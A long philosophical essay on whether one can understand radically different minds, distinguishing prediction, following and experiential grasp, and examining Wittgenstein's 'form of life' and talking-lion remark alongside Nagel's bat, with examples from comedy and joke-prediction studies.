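# Shared forms of life and the limits of understanding radically different minds

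## Three things that understanding a mind can mean

Philosophers disagree about how far one creature can understand another that lives or perceives very differently. The question arises for foreign societies, animals, people who have never had sight or hearing, and more recently computer systems that model humans. Two examples have shaped the debate. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, first published in 1974, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (2024) argued that humans cannot conceive what it is like for a bat to perceive the world by sonar.

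People often cite the lion and the bat together, but whether they illustrate the same point depends on the kind of understanding meant. In ordinary speech, "understanding" covers at least three things. *Prediction* is saying correctly what a creature will do or say, by whatever method. *Following* someone is making sense of what they do and care about, well enough to respond to them as others in their life do. *Experiential grasp* is knowing what an experience is like for the one who has it. Old friends usually understand each other in all three ways, which is probably why we use one word for all three.

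### A comedian who isn't funny

Suppose Anna's husband adores a certain stand-up comedian. She has sat through the act a dozen times and has never laughed. By now she knows the signs (a long pause, a drop in the voice, a glance at the front row) and can predict the audience's laughs almost perfectly. But she does not see what is funny. When her husband's friends trade lines from the act over dinner, she quotes the wrong ones, or quotes the right ones in a way that makes them unfunny. She also does not know the amusement the others feel. Other things have amused her, so she knows what amusement is like in general, but she has no idea how this act could feel amusing.

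Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, finds the same gap between predicting and understanding someone in Wittgenstein's late notes. Wittgenstein imagines a man who gets angry where nobody else sees a reason and is unmoved by what excites everyone else. He suggests that with experience we might stop being surprised by the man's reactions and "still not be able to follow him". Schroeder illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman, Mr Lambert, puts a bag over his head whenever a customer says "mattress", and takes it off when his colleagues stand in a tea chest and sing *Jerusalem*. His behaviour is completely regular, but viewers still can't make sense of it.

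Part of following a person is seeing that his steps suit his aims. A child on the floor of a stock exchange cannot see this about the traders. An alcoholic who takes another glass, knowing how the evening will end, is hard to follow in this way even for someone who can explain the causes of addiction. But Schroeder argues that fitting means to ends is not enough, because people can pursue very odd ends sensibly. Anna can see that the comedian pauses to build tension and get laughs, but she has difficulty with the taste that the whole performance serves. Schroeder's own example also involves humour. A listener may recognise a slightly bawdy remark as a joke but find it childish or offensive, and so be unable to play along in reply.

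Schroeder tests for this strongest sense of understanding by asking whether one could imagine doing the same oneself, and concludes that it requires some moral and aesthetic agreement. That seems too strong as a general requirement, since a teetotaller can follow a friend's love of wine well enough to commiserate properly over a dropped bottle. Following requires being able to take part in the exchange, and sharing the taste is the easiest way to gain that ability, though perhaps not the only one.

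Prediction needs much less than this, and can even work without access to the jokes. *Timing In stand-up Comedy* (Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained on recordings of 90 stand-up specials to judge, at moments when nobody was laughing, whether a new laugh would begin within two seconds. Its score was how often it rated a moment just before a laugh above a moment with no laugh coming, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Given only the pattern of laughter over the previous ten seconds, the program scored 0.643. Adding the comedian's words and movements and the camera shots raised this only to 0.647, so almost all of the program's predictive ability came from the pattern of recent laughter. The prediction is weak, and the program received the words only as a summary of each minute's topic, so the result is not evidence that jokes hardly matter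 to laughter.

A better-known experiment is a more impressive case of predicting a mind without following it. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared people with a recommender system, the kind of software that suggests films or books, at guessing which jokes a given person would find funny. In one trial, described by Cass Sunstein in the Valley News (2016), the researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Each visitor rated 12 jokes, saw their partner's ratings of four, and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight. The visitors did fairly well, but the system, which used ratings from 454 people, did better. It had learned how ratings of some jokes go with ratings of others, and its calculation didn't depend on what makes any of them funny.

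### Each kind without the others

Jokes also show the reverse, that people can follow a speaker without being able to predict her. According to the incongruity theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes as now the dominant account of humour in philosophy and psychology, people laugh at what violates their expectations, as when a punch line breaks the expectation created by the set-up. In Mae West's line "Marriage is a great institution, but I'm not ready for an institution", the listener gets the joke by going back and hearing the first "institution" differently. Someone who gets it at once, and could answer in kind, may have had no idea it was coming. A comedian's ideal audience follows her perfectly but cannot guess the next line. Even with the full text in hand, people are poor at picking out the lines that made a live audience laugh. In a test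 using stand-up transcripts, reported in Romanowski, Valois and Fukui's *From Punchlines to Predictions* (2025), people scored 41%, against 51% for the best language models of the time.

Experiential grasp can also occur alone. In the earlier example of the man who gets angry for no visible reason, anyone who has been furious knows roughly what his anger is like. But that knowledge would not have helped a bystander predict the outburst or understand afterwards what it was about.

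A clean case of following without experiential grasp is harder to find, at least in comedy. Levinson (1998), in *Humour*, counts a thing as funny if it "pleases appropriate people through being grasped", which ties the pleasure closely to the grasping. Still, the two are distinct, since Anna's husband, at the show on the evening after a funeral, might get every joke and feel no mirth. But he remembers what the mirth was like, so he has not really lost his experiential grasp. A better case comes from outside comedy. Nagel writes that the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth has a character that is not accessible to him. But a hearing and sighted friend may easily follow such a person's impatience with a late taxi, or pride in a daughter.

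Following also comes in degrees, and a person can follow someone in one respect but not in another. *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats* (Sandis, 2015) describes a scene from the cartoon *Futurama* in which two aliens watch the sitcom *Friends* and laugh at all the jokes, but then one asks the other why Ross, the largest friend, does not simply eat the other five. Knowing someone for a long time does not guarantee following them either. Elizabeth Anscombe, Wittgenstein's pupil and translator, said that she supposed she had known him well and was very sure she had not understood him.

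Even someone who did understand him might not have been able to explain him to her. Sandis doubts that information would be enough. A person who "gets" a friend can tell a third party any number of facts about him, but the facts alone won't make the third party get him too. Philosophers who study understanding in general, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, disagree about whether one person can pass it on to another by telling. Some hold that understanding is an ability, and that abilities can't be passed on this way. Others point to easy cases. When a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", everyone at the table understands why, because they already know about roads, meetings and being late. On this second view, telling succeeds when the listener has the right background, and for minds very unlike one's own the question is what that background has to include.

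### What would have to be shared

The general claim at issue is that to understand a mind one must share something with it. It comes in two versions.

In the version that philosophers draw from Wittgenstein, understanding a mind requires sharing what he called a *form of life*, meaning the activities, reactions and ways of living in which a language has its place. Someone may know what all of a community's words mean and still not understand its people, having never lived among anyone who bargains, mourns or teases as they do.

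In Nagel's version, understanding a mind requires sharing a kind of experience with it. A *point of view*, in his sense, is a type of perspective that many individuals can occupy, and one person can often say quite correctly what another's experience is like. But Nagel thinks this is possible only for someone similar enough to the other to take up that point of view, and that success becomes less likely the more the two differ.

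An observer can meet one of these requirements without meeting another. A woman blind from birth shares her family's way of living but lacks one kind of experience that they have. She may follow her sister better than anyone else does, yet have trouble knowing what it is like to see red. A traveller in a country with unfamiliar customs sees and hears much as the inhabitants do but has trouble following them. Both are *outsiders*, meaning observers, human or machine, who lack either the way of living or the kind of experience in question. Because they lack different things, we should not expect them to fail in the same way.

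Neither version, as stated, includes the claim that an outsider cannot predict. The joke experiment is a reason to doubt that claim, since the recommender system shared neither a sense of humour nor anything else with the museum visitors. Prediction might still be harder without a shared life or a shared kind of experience, because of how people ordinarily go about it.

### Two ways of reading a mind

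*Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the two main accounts that psychologists and philosophers give of how people work out what others think and want. According to simulation theory, a chess player imagines being in her opponent's place, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. According to the rival account, called theory-theory, she applies general knowledge about minds, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Similarly, an engineer can predict an aeroplane's behaviour by calculating it from aerodynamics or by testing a model, and in simulation the model is one's own mind. Many theorists now think people use both methods.

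An outsider lacks a good model for simulation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends entirely on how much physics he knows. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, who defend simulation, granted this for the bridge. They replied that simulating something radically different requires a theory to guide the simulation, whereas one human being can simulate another just by running a similar process. This reply defends simulation between people but leaves an outsider with much less use for it. Even among people, simulators tend to assume that others think or want what they themselves would, and this error should get worse as the likeness gets weaker. Anna cannot work out where the laughs come by trying the jokes on herself, because none of them make her laugh. She has to rely on rules about pauses and voices, which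 are good but took her a dozen performances to learn.

### How firm a limit is

The claim that an outsider "cannot" understand may mean several things. Some limits are practical, and more time or better equipment would remove them. For example, a traveller has had two weeks and needs three years, or a biologist cannot get close enough to the animals.

Other limits are psychological. In 1949 Wittgenstein wrote to the economist Piero Sraffa, once a close friend, that certain people find it impossible or nearly impossible to understand each other because of "the differences of their whole lives". Sandis takes this despair to be about temperament and biography, and contrasts it with the idea that other minds are hidden by their very nature, which Wittgenstein spent years attacking. Someone may be right to feel that they will never understand a certain person, even if understanding that person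 is possible in principle.

A limit of principle would remain even if every practical and psychological obstacle were removed. Nagel raises the possibility of such a limit when he writes that an understanding of bat or Martian experience "may be permanently denied to us by the limits of our nature". By writing "may", he allows that someone could develop the concepts that people now lack. By writing "us", he restricts the limit to creatures built like human beings, so another bat would presumably not face it. It would take a further argument to show that *no* outsider, whatever its nature or concepts, could ever know what a bat's experience is like. Decades of failed attempts by human beings would not show this, since practical and psychological limits could also explain the failures.

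## What Wittgenstein meant by a form of life

Wittgenstein never defined "form of life". The phrase appears five times in *Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953). Three uses are in the numbered remarks of Part I, which he had finished by 1945, and two are in later remarks that his editors printed as Part II after his death. Some scholars treat Part II as a separate work, so Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, counts only three uses. He also thinks the phrase matters much less than the ideas around it.

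German readers may not have needed a definition of *Lebensform*, since Boncompagni (2022), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life*, shows that the word was common by the 1930s. Biologists used it for kinds of organism, and a 1905 book with the word as its title dealt with manners, fashion and travel. Wittgenstein's drafts give some idea of what he meant by it. According to Boncompagni (2015), in *Elucidating Forms of Life*, he first used the word in 1936, where an earlier English version had "culture", and in 1939 he approved "way of living" as a translation.

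### Words and what people do with them

Near the start of the book, Wittgenstein imagines a builder and an assistant whose whole language is four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls "Slab!" and the assistant brings one, as he has learned to do. Wittgenstein calls such a use of words, together with the activity it belongs to, a *language-game*. In a slightly richer language, "Five slabs" could be a report on what is in the pile or an order to fetch them. Even if the speaker used the same tone for both, the difference would lie in what people do with the words. A newcomer who knew only which object each word goes with would not know whether to fetch the slabs.

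In remark 19 Wittgenstein suggests imagining a language made up only of orders and reports in battle, and adds that "to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life". Hacker doubts that anyone can really imagine this language. He asks why people who shout warnings in battle would hunt in silence, and how they would teach their children to speak. He considers this weakness in the example harmless. It may even help Wittgenstein, because to answer such questions we have to work out how these people hunt, cook and bring up children.

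Remark 23 lists many language-games, including giving orders, guessing riddles, telling jokes, thanking, cursing and praying. Wittgenstein writes there that speaking is "part of an activity, or of a form of life". In *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life and Ways of Living*, Moyal-Sharrock (2016) stresses the word "part" and objects to calling each language-game a form of life. Her example, "Don't cry", makes sense only because human beings sometimes cry. But people in some cultures say it to comfort the bereaved, and in others they say it to tell a man that men don't cry. Someone could know what both words mean and still not know which the speaker was doing.

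### Agreeing in a form of life

In remark 241, an imagined objector asks whether Wittgenstein is saying that human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein replies that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement "not in opinions but in form of life". Remark 242 adds that to communicate, people must agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions.

Measuring requires people to agree broadly in their results as well as in their definitions. Suppose everyone in a village accepts the same metre rule and the same instructions for laying it along a table. The first person to measure the table gets 1.2 metres, the next gets 3 and the next 0.7, and when they try again, each gets a new result. As Hacker points out, the practice of measuring would then cease to exist. The villagers would still share a definition of "metre", but they couldn't use it to measure anything.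 Broad agreement in results makes it meaningful to ask how long the table is, but it doesn't make the majority's answer correct.

People who agree in form of life can disagree strongly about nearly everything else. In a 2024 reply to critics, Boncompagni takes up Lars Hertzberg's example of a baseball pitcher and a batter, who want opposite things but whose actions fit together as one game. Likewise, two neighbours who have argued about taxes for thirty years agree in form of life, because each knows what the other counts as a tax and as a reason.

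The best-known of the five uses, in Part II, concerns the same kind of agreement. Wittgenstein observes that mathematicians don't generally quarrel over the results of calculations, and points out that he is not saying why. He then writes that forms of life are what "has to be accepted, the given". In a 1946 draft, he gave the examples of punishing certain actions, giving orders, describing colours and taking an interest in other people's feelings. If a child keeps asking why we call this colour red, eventually we can only answer that this is what we do.

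In context, Wittgenstein's remark that forms of life have to be "accepted" is about where explanations stop. Some readers have taken it as advice to put up with society as it is, and have called him a conservative. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell rejected that reading. A person can accept, in Wittgenstein's sense, that people punish each other and still campaign against a particular punishment.

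### Interpreting an unknown language

Villagers learn to measure by growing up in the village, but an adult newcomer needs another starting point. In remark 206, Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in a country whose language is completely strange to her, and asks when we would say that the people there give orders, obey them or rebel against them. He answers that we interpret an unknown language by reference to "the common behaviour of mankind". Suppose the explorer hears a man shout something and sees a boy put down his stick and go for water. She guesses that the shout was an order because she knows what it looks like when someone is sent on an errand. If the boy scowls and stays where he is, she may guess that he is disobeying. An observer who had never seen anyone give an order would have no basis for either guess.

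The explorer can make this start without sharing the local customs, because she needs only the behaviour that human beings have in common. The remark is therefore more encouraging for her than for an observer who lacks that behaviour.

In remark 207 Wittgenstein changes the case. The people now go about the usual human activities, and their behavior seems intelligible. They also make sounds that seem like speech, and their actions depend on these sounds, since if we gag one of them his actions fall into confusion. But we find the "language" impossible to learn, because there is no regular connection between the sounds and the actions. Wittgenstein concludes that there isn't enough regularity for us to call it a language.

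Speech that an explorer cannot make sense of may still be a language. Wittgenstein stipulates that the regular connection is missing, but a real explorer could never be sure of that, because a regularity too complicated for her to notice would look the same. The example does show that people can make good sense of what others do without understanding anything they say.

### The dog at the door

The remaining use, at the start of Part II, compares human beings with dogs. Wittgenstein can easily imagine an animal angry, frightened, happy or startled. He writes that a dog believes its master is at the door, but asks whether it can also believe its master will come the day after tomorrow. He then asks what the dog is unable to do here, and how he himself does it.

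Suppose a man leaves on Monday and is due back on Wednesday. His daughter turns down an invitation for Wednesday, buys his favourite cheese the day before, and would be startled if he walked in on Tuesday. The dog lies by the door. Nothing the dog does on Monday evening would show that it expects him on Wednesday rather than Tuesday, or that it expects him rather than simply misses him. Even if the man had come home every second day for years, and the dog went to the door only on those days, this would show only that on each of those days the dog expected him that day. An animal that prepared for an arrival two days away would be a harder case. But the daughter's belief about Wednesday belongs to a life that includes calendars, invitations and shopping, and the dog has nothing like them.

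Wittgenstein also suggests that only creatures with language can hope, since the phenomena of hope are "modes of this complicated form of life". He compares hope to a concept that describes a feature of handwriting, which doesn't apply to beings that don't write. The claim about hope is more doubtful, because a dog that wags its tail as its owner goes to get the food looks hopeful. Hacker defends Wittgenstein by pointing out that people can hope only for what they think is possible but not inevitable. Nobody can hope to meet Julius Caesar tomorrow, or hope that Wednesday will follow Tuesday this week. Hacker thinks that a creature must therefore grasp these limits in order to hope, and that grasping them takes language.

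Hacker's requirement seems too strong. The dog's apparent hopes stay within the bounds, and Hacker needs a further argument to show that the dog must also understand those bounds. Boncompagni allows that people do speak of dogs hoping in elementary cases. The example of the day after tomorrow doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved.

The example shows a limit on what the dog can believe. It doesn't show that people can't understand dogs, since the dog has no beliefs about Wednesday for his owner to miss. But the dog can't follow the family's talk about when the man will be back. So a difference in form of life can leave one side unable to follow the other without the reverse being true.

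### One form of life or many

Wittgenstein's comparison with dogs suggests that there is one human form of life, but his remarks about imagined languages, and the draft in which he wrote "culture", suggest that there are many. Cavell allowed for both readings. Moyal-Sharrock reports that he distinguished between a vertical, biological dimension, along which human life differs from the lives of other creatures, and a horizontal one, along which human cultures differ from each other.

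Hacker thinks that only cultural differences distinguish one human form of life from another, and he denies that the whole species shares a single one. He points out that some societies have been content to count "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many". He also thinks that the Elizabethans did not share our form of life, even though they spoke our language. The philosopher Newton Garver held that all human beings share one form of life, and that the only others are those of animals and of the tribes Wittgenstein made up.

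Moyal-Sharrock, following Gertrude Conway, proposes that there is one human form of life and many forms of human life. Learning a language belongs to the one all humans share, while algebra, map-making and parliamentary elections belong only to some of the many. She thinks the shared form is not purely biological, and cites John Canfield's hypothesis that every known human culture has customs of greeting, requesting, refusing and make-believe.

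Wittgenstein's manuscripts don't fit any of these schemes very well. In a passage from the early 1940s that Boncompagni translates, he imagines arriving in a foreign country and finding a form of life there that we would call giving and following orders. He adds that there may be a people with no form of life corresponding to our greeting. This is compatible with Canfield's hypothesis, which is about actual cultures, but it counts against Moyal-Sharrock's claim that a single way of acting is never a form of life, since greeting seems to be one here. Wittgenstein apparently used the phrase for anything from a greeting to the whole life of a species.

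Much of this dispute is about how to use a word. Hacker agrees that human beings naturally cry out in pain and look where someone points, and Moyal-Sharrock agrees that algebra is local. They disagree more about the role of what humans share. Moyal-Sharrock thinks it is what allows any human being to begin to understand any other, and that it therefore rules out relativism. Hacker relies on imagination instead. For example, he makes sense of measuring with an elastic ruler by comparing it to valuing goods in a foreign currency whose exchange rate keeps changing. He counts more forms of life than anyone else discussed here, but denies that they are closed to each other.

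### Limits of meaning, or a reminder

Other readings seem to lead to a stricter limit. In his first book, the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein wrote that "the limits of my language mean the limits of my world". The philosopher Bernard Williams, as Boncompagni summarises him, took the later work to make the same claim about *our* language and *our* world. A form of life would then be a condition for anything to have meaning for us, and not just one more thing we can study.

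Jonathan Lear tried to hold both that we can observe and describe our form of life and that it is what makes any description possible. If that is right, we cannot step outside our way of thinking to compare it with a completely different one, because we would be using our own to make the comparison.

Norman Malcolm, a student and friend of Wittgenstein's, objected that whenever Wittgenstein writes "we" he means some definite group. We can understand other groups only through our own language and way of seeing things, but Malcolm denied that this leads to any form of idealism, the doctrine that the world depends on minds. It doesn't obviously limit understanding either. Portuguese speakers who learn Finnish have to start from Portuguese, and many of them end up speaking good Finnish.

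Boncompagni doubts that Wittgenstein had a theory of forms of life. She calls the notion a "methodological reminder" for philosophers puzzled by a word to look at what people do when they use it. This would explain why he never defined the phrase and why he used it for different purposes. He compared imaginary cultures in 1936 and 1937, focused mostly on rules and agreement from about 1938 to 1944, and after the war asked where explanations end. In *Gesturing Towards The Contingent*, Hertzberg agrees that the concept's role is methodological.

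Meredith Williams, in *The Human Form of Life*, objects that if the phrase points us to the connection between language and our being animals, it must mean something, and we can ask what. She thinks it means a single human form of life in which language is part of everything, starting with a child's first words. Boncompagni answered that she had never called the phrase meaningless. She said its meaning was familiar and Wittgenstein could use it without explaining it, much as we can tell a friend to look at the context without having a theory of contexts.

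This reading seems to me the most convincing account of what Wittgenstein was doing, mainly because it is the only one that doesn't have to explain away some of his uses of the phrase. But it makes the phrase harder to use in an argument. A reminder to look at what people do doesn't imply anything about whom we can't understand, so anyone who claims that understanding requires a shared form of life has to supply the theory that Wittgenstein left out.

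### Who counts as an outsider

An Elizabethan glove-maker who turned up in present-day London would know most of the words he heard. On Hacker's reading, he would still have a different form of life from Londoners, as many foreigners do. On Garver's reading, he would have the same one as everybody else, and only animals and invented beings lack it. Moyal-Sharrock would say that he shares the human form of life but not the local one. He would recognise a mother scolding her son but not know how to use a cash machine.

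The stricter readings have odder results. If there is more than one "we", as Bernard Williams thought, the glove-maker may belong to a different one, and he and the Londoners might each distort what they see of the other. On Lear's view there is only one "we", and it seems to include anyone whose life we can describe at all, so a complete outsider would have to be a being we could barely imagine. Boncompagni's reading gives no general answer, because one would have to ask which of our words give the glove-maker trouble and what we do with them that he doesn't.

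The glove-maker also suggests that people can share a form of life by degrees. Wittgenstein says something close to this in Part II, where he asks whether people's words would still be colour-words if they disagreed about which flowers were red and which blue. He answers that there are "evidently differences of degree here". He thinks the same is true of arithmetic. With less agreement, people would be learning a technique more or less different from ours, until at some point we no longer recognised it. Hacker, too, thinks it pointless to ask whether all English speakers share a form of life unless one has a particular question in mind.

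The notion of a form of life is loose, but vagueness alone doesn't prevent it from setting a limit. Hacker recalls Wittgenstein's example of a siren whose tone changes from low to high. There may be no exact point at which the low tone ends, but nobody confuses the low tone with the high one. Similarly, there is no moment when a child's crying first becomes pretence, although a newborn cannot pretend and most six-year-olds can.

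A more serious difficulty is that no single scale measures how much of a form of life two people share. The glove-maker may share more with a London tailor than the tailor's own children do when the subject is stitching, and much less when it is pensions. So a claim about the limits of understanding has to be specific. The dog is evidence for one such claim, that nobody can follow talk about Wednesday without some practice of reckoning days. The claim that nobody can understand those who have a different form of life is too vague until someone says what they do differently and what we fail to follow as a result.

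Explanations that appeal to forms of life can also be circular. If our only evidence that two peoples have different forms of life is that they don't understand each other, the difference can't explain why they don't. The dog example avoids this, because we can find out that dogs keep no calendar without first deciding how much they understand.

Even an outsider who clearly lacks some practice may not need to take it up. Moyal-Sharrock writes that one need not belong to a form of human life to understand it, though one must be able to share its perspective. Her example is religion. An atheist from a devout family can often tell whether a prayer is a plea or a formality, and knows what to say to the person who has just prayed.

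## The talking lion and what Wittgenstein's remark says

Remark 327 in Part II of the *Philosophical Investigations* is a single sentence: "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." Wittgenstein adds no explanation, and people usually quote the sentence on its own. Readers disagree widely about what it means. Philippe de Lara held that Wittgenstein made it deliberately ambiguous, so that it is true, false or nonsensical depending on how one reads it. Sandis calls its reception "incredibly muddled" in *Understanding the Lion for Real* (2025, first published in 2012). Schroeder blames the muddle on readers ignoring the surrounding remarks.

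### The usual argument

Many people who quote the remark take it as the conclusion of an argument about language, which Baron states plainly in *If a lion could talk*. People everywhere eat, live in families and advise each other, so we can expect to find talk about these things in every human language. Lions eat too, and they live in prides, which are a little like families. But they probably don't give each other advice, and they may do things that would be as foreign to us as advice would be to them. We would have the same trouble understanding any rational beings who lived very differently from us.

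Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. What words mean depends on the form of life in which speakers use them.
2. Lions have a different form of life from human beings.
3. Nobody can understand words that belong to a form of life they do not share.
4. So if lions could talk, human beings could not understand what they said.

People usually leave out step 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

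Wittgenstein's own examples support the claim that meaning depends on a form of life. A newcomer to the building site who knows only which object the word "slab" refers to doesn't know whether to fetch one. This shows that we would have to find out what lions do with their words, but it gives us no reason to think we couldn't.

The lions in the Serengeti have a different form of life from ours, but the argument needs this to be true of lions that talk. If speaking is part of an activity, as Wittgenstein holds, then a lion that talked would also do some of the things people do with words. Suppose one lion tells another that the buffalo have moved to the river, and the other asks how many there are. These two have a good deal in common with a pair of human hunters. The more easily we can imagine their noises as talk, the less foreign their life becomes, so the first two steps of the argument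 are in tension.

Step 3 is the weakest. The atheist from a devout family understands prayers without praying, and Wittgenstein's explorer begins to interpret an unknown language by relying on the behaviour she shares with its speakers. She would share less behaviour with lions, but still some, since lions get hungry and tired and defend their young. Baron's examples suggest that a lion's remarks about food would be fairly easy to understand, while its remarks about whatever lions do that we don't would be hard. A weaker premise is plausible, that nobody can understand talk about an activity without some idea of what the activity is. But it implies only that we wouldn't understand a lion on certain subjects until we had learned more about lions.

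### The remarks around the lion

A repaired version of this argument probably still wouldn't be Wittgenstein's. The remarks just before the one about the lion are about the idea that other people's thoughts and feelings are hidden inside them.

In remark 323, Wittgenstein considers the sentence "What is internal is hidden from us". He replies that the future is hidden from us too, and asks whether an astronomer thinks like this when he calculates an eclipse. In remark 324, he writes that when he sees someone writhing in pain with an evident cause, he does not think that the person's feelings are nevertheless hidden from him. He then turns to people who are a mystery to us, such as the inhabitants of a strange country whose language we have mastered. In remark 326, he calls the sentence "I can't know what is going on in him" a picture, which expresses a conviction but doesn't give the reasons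 for it. Schroeder compares it to a student saying that chemistry is a closed book to her, which tells us that she doesn't understand it but not why.

The remark about the lion comes next, and Wittgenstein's drafts make its connection to what precedes it clearer than the printed text does. In one notebook he adds that the lion becomes an enigma to us "through a certain kind of behaviour". So the difficulty begins with what lions do, before they speak. Majetschak's *A misleading parallel* dates the manuscripts containing another draft to between October 1948 and March 1949. In that draft, Wittgenstein follows the lion with the more general remark that even if someone were to express everything that is "within him", "we wouldn't necessarily ...". He left this sentence out of the later version, though it might have prevented a good deal of argument about zoology.

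The German text also counts against the usual argument. Wittgenstein wrote "wir könnten ihn nicht verstehn", where "ihn" refers to the lion. The German word for language is feminine, so he would have written "sie" if he had meant the lion's language. The English "it" could refer to either, but Elizabeth Anscombe's translation has "him", which refers to the lion.

### Looking into a mind

Schroeder thinks the remark, like much of Wittgenstein's later work, is directed against what Schroeder calls the *inner-object conception* of the mind. On this view, understanding someone means seeing the thoughts and feelings hidden inside them, and when we fail to understand them, it is because we can't see in.

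The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held a version of this view about words. He thought a word has meaning because an image or idea accompanies it in the speaker's mind, which suggests that the hearer understands the word by having the same image or idea. But two people may both picture an Alsatian when they hear a word, although one takes it to mean "dog" and the other "Alsatian". Conversely, Schroeder points out, someone may picture the same snowy street on hearing "winter", "snow" and "Advent" without confusing the three words. And people very often understand "winter" without picturing anything.

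Richer mental content doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a man watches a friend write down 1, 5, 11, 19, and suddenly says, "Now I can go on". He has seen that the next number is 29. The series is infinite, so the whole of it can't have passed through his mind. A formula may have, but someone can have a formula in mind without knowing what to do with it. Schroeder concludes that understanding is an ability. The man may have acquired it in an instant, but we couldn't tell that he had it from a list of what was in his mind at that instant.

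Wittgenstein applies the same thought to what speakers mean. Elsewhere in Part II he writes that even God, looking into our minds, could not have seen there "whom we were speaking of". Wittgenstein denies only that God could have read this off from the words and images going through our heads. An omniscient God would still know whom we meant.

In Wittgenstein's view, what a speaker means can depend on facts other than what passes through his mind. Near the end of Part I of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he discusses a person in pain who says "It'll soon stop" while someone nearby tunes a piano. Meaning the pain really does differ from meaning the piano, but the speaker need not have been concentrating on either. Part of the difference is how he would have answered if someone had asked him which he meant. That is a fact about the past, though not about anything that passed through his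 mind. Similarly, a woman who says "I must go and see John today" may know several Johns. Wittgenstein agrees that something connects her words with one of them, but denies that it is a mental mechanism. Knowing whom she promised to visit would help more in finding out which John she means than knowing whose face she was picturing.

If the speaker would have answered "the piano", something in him must arguably account for this, and a God who inspected his brain as well as his conscious thoughts could perhaps work out what he would have said. Wittgenstein's point still holds, since God would then be predicting an answer, not finding a meaning that was already there to see. But the example doesn't show that someone who examined a person completely would still not know what he meant.

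The remarks about the piano may also show where the lion belongs. The piano tuner appears in the last thirty pages or so of Part I. Wittgenstein's editors reported that he would have cut much of those pages and replaced it with material from Part II, where the lion appears. If the editors were right, he intended the lion for a discussion of whether meaning and understanding are things that happen inside us.

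### A lion that tells us everything

In the remark about God, an observer looks into a mind, whereas in the remark about the lion, the creature itself expresses what is in its mind. Schroeder reconstructs the reasoning as follows. We find some of the lion's behaviour baffling, and according to the inner-object picture, this is because we can't see the thoughts behind it. If that picture were correct, we would understand the lion once it put its thoughts into words. We still wouldn't, so the picture is wrong. On this reading, it helps to take the remark as saying that *even* if a lion could talk, we wouldn't understand it.

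Schroeder's example is a male lion that takes over a pride and kills his predecessor's cubs. If we find this strange, hearing the lion announce that he is going to kill the cubs will hardly help us understand it.

This makes things too easy, because the lion announces only what we can already see. A lion that expressed everything within him would presumably also say how he felt about the cubs. Suppose he said that their smell drove him wild, as if he had come home and found a stranger in his bed. Anyone who has been jealous might begin to understand him and still be appalled.

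Wittgenstein allows that hearing someone's thoughts can help us understand that person. In a passage from the same notes, which Sandis quotes, he imagines a man who behaves as if complicated thoughts were going on in him, and who then recites these thoughts. Wittgenstein says that he would now see how they led to the man's actions, and that the man would cease to be a riddle to him. So speech sometimes removes the mystery and sometimes doesn't, and the draft allows for both cases by saying only that we wouldn't "necessarily" understand. The printed remark omits this qualification and is stronger than it needs to be, because a single creature that tells us everything and still baffles us would be enough to refute the inner-object picture.

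A defender of the picture could reply that words never convey everything, including what the lion's rage feels like to him, and that perhaps this is what we fail to understand. This reply doesn't fit the man in Wittgenstein's notes who gets angry for no visible reason. Bystanders already know roughly what his anger is like, and knowing it more exactly would not tell them why a remark about the weather set it off. Whether words could convey the feelings of a creature with experiences quite unlike ours is a different problem, which Wittgenstein doesn't discuss here.

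### A language nobody could learn

Hans-Johann Glock's reading is closer to the usual argument. He suggests, as a charitable interpretation, that if lions had a language of complex growls and roars, we could never learn it, because their form of life and range of behaviour are so alien to us.

Schroeder objects that the pronoun shows Wittgenstein wrote of understanding the lion, not its language, and that Glock's reading contradicts remark 207, about the people whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions. Schroeder takes Wittgenstein to hold there that we could not call noises a language if we could not learn to understand them. On that view, a feline language that nobody could learn would not be a language.

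The objection from the pronoun is the better one. Remark 207 is about sounds that lack the regularity a language needs, but Glock's lions might growl in regular ways that human beings were too slow to pick up. So Schroeder needs the stronger principle that whatever we can't learn is not a language.

Glock's reading has another weakness, which comes from his own account of learning a foreign language. He thinks that learners must share patterns of behaviour with its speakers, and that this requires common perceptual capacities, needs and emotions. His example of creatures who would leave us at a loss is a race of spherical Martians. But lions see and hear, get hungry, play as cubs and lose their tempers. By Glock's own test, they are a much more promising case than the Martians, so it is hard to see why we could *never* learn their language.

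### A human being in the shape of a lion

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, in their commentary on the *Investigations*, think the idea of a talking lion is itself the problem. Lions' behaviour and natural dispositions differ so much from ours that no noise they could make would count as speech. Any talking lion we can imagine is therefore a human being in the shape of a lion. Fairy tales support this view. In C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, for example, the children understand the lion Aslan when he speaks.

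Schroeder finds this plausible, but doubts that Wittgenstein was saying it. There may be something incoherent in the idea of a talking lion, but people often say sensible things based on impossible suppositions. "If I were you, I would stop smoking" is good advice, and it would be silly to object that one person can't be another. To show that a supposition is impossible, one has to draw an absurd conclusion from it. Schroeder suggests that someone arguing that time travel is impossible might say that a person who could do it "might just as well be a married bachelor". Nobody would argue for this by saying that time travellers could never get as far back as the eighteenth century. Likewise, if Wittgenstein had wanted to say that lions can't talk, it would have been very odd to say that we wouldn't understand them if they did.

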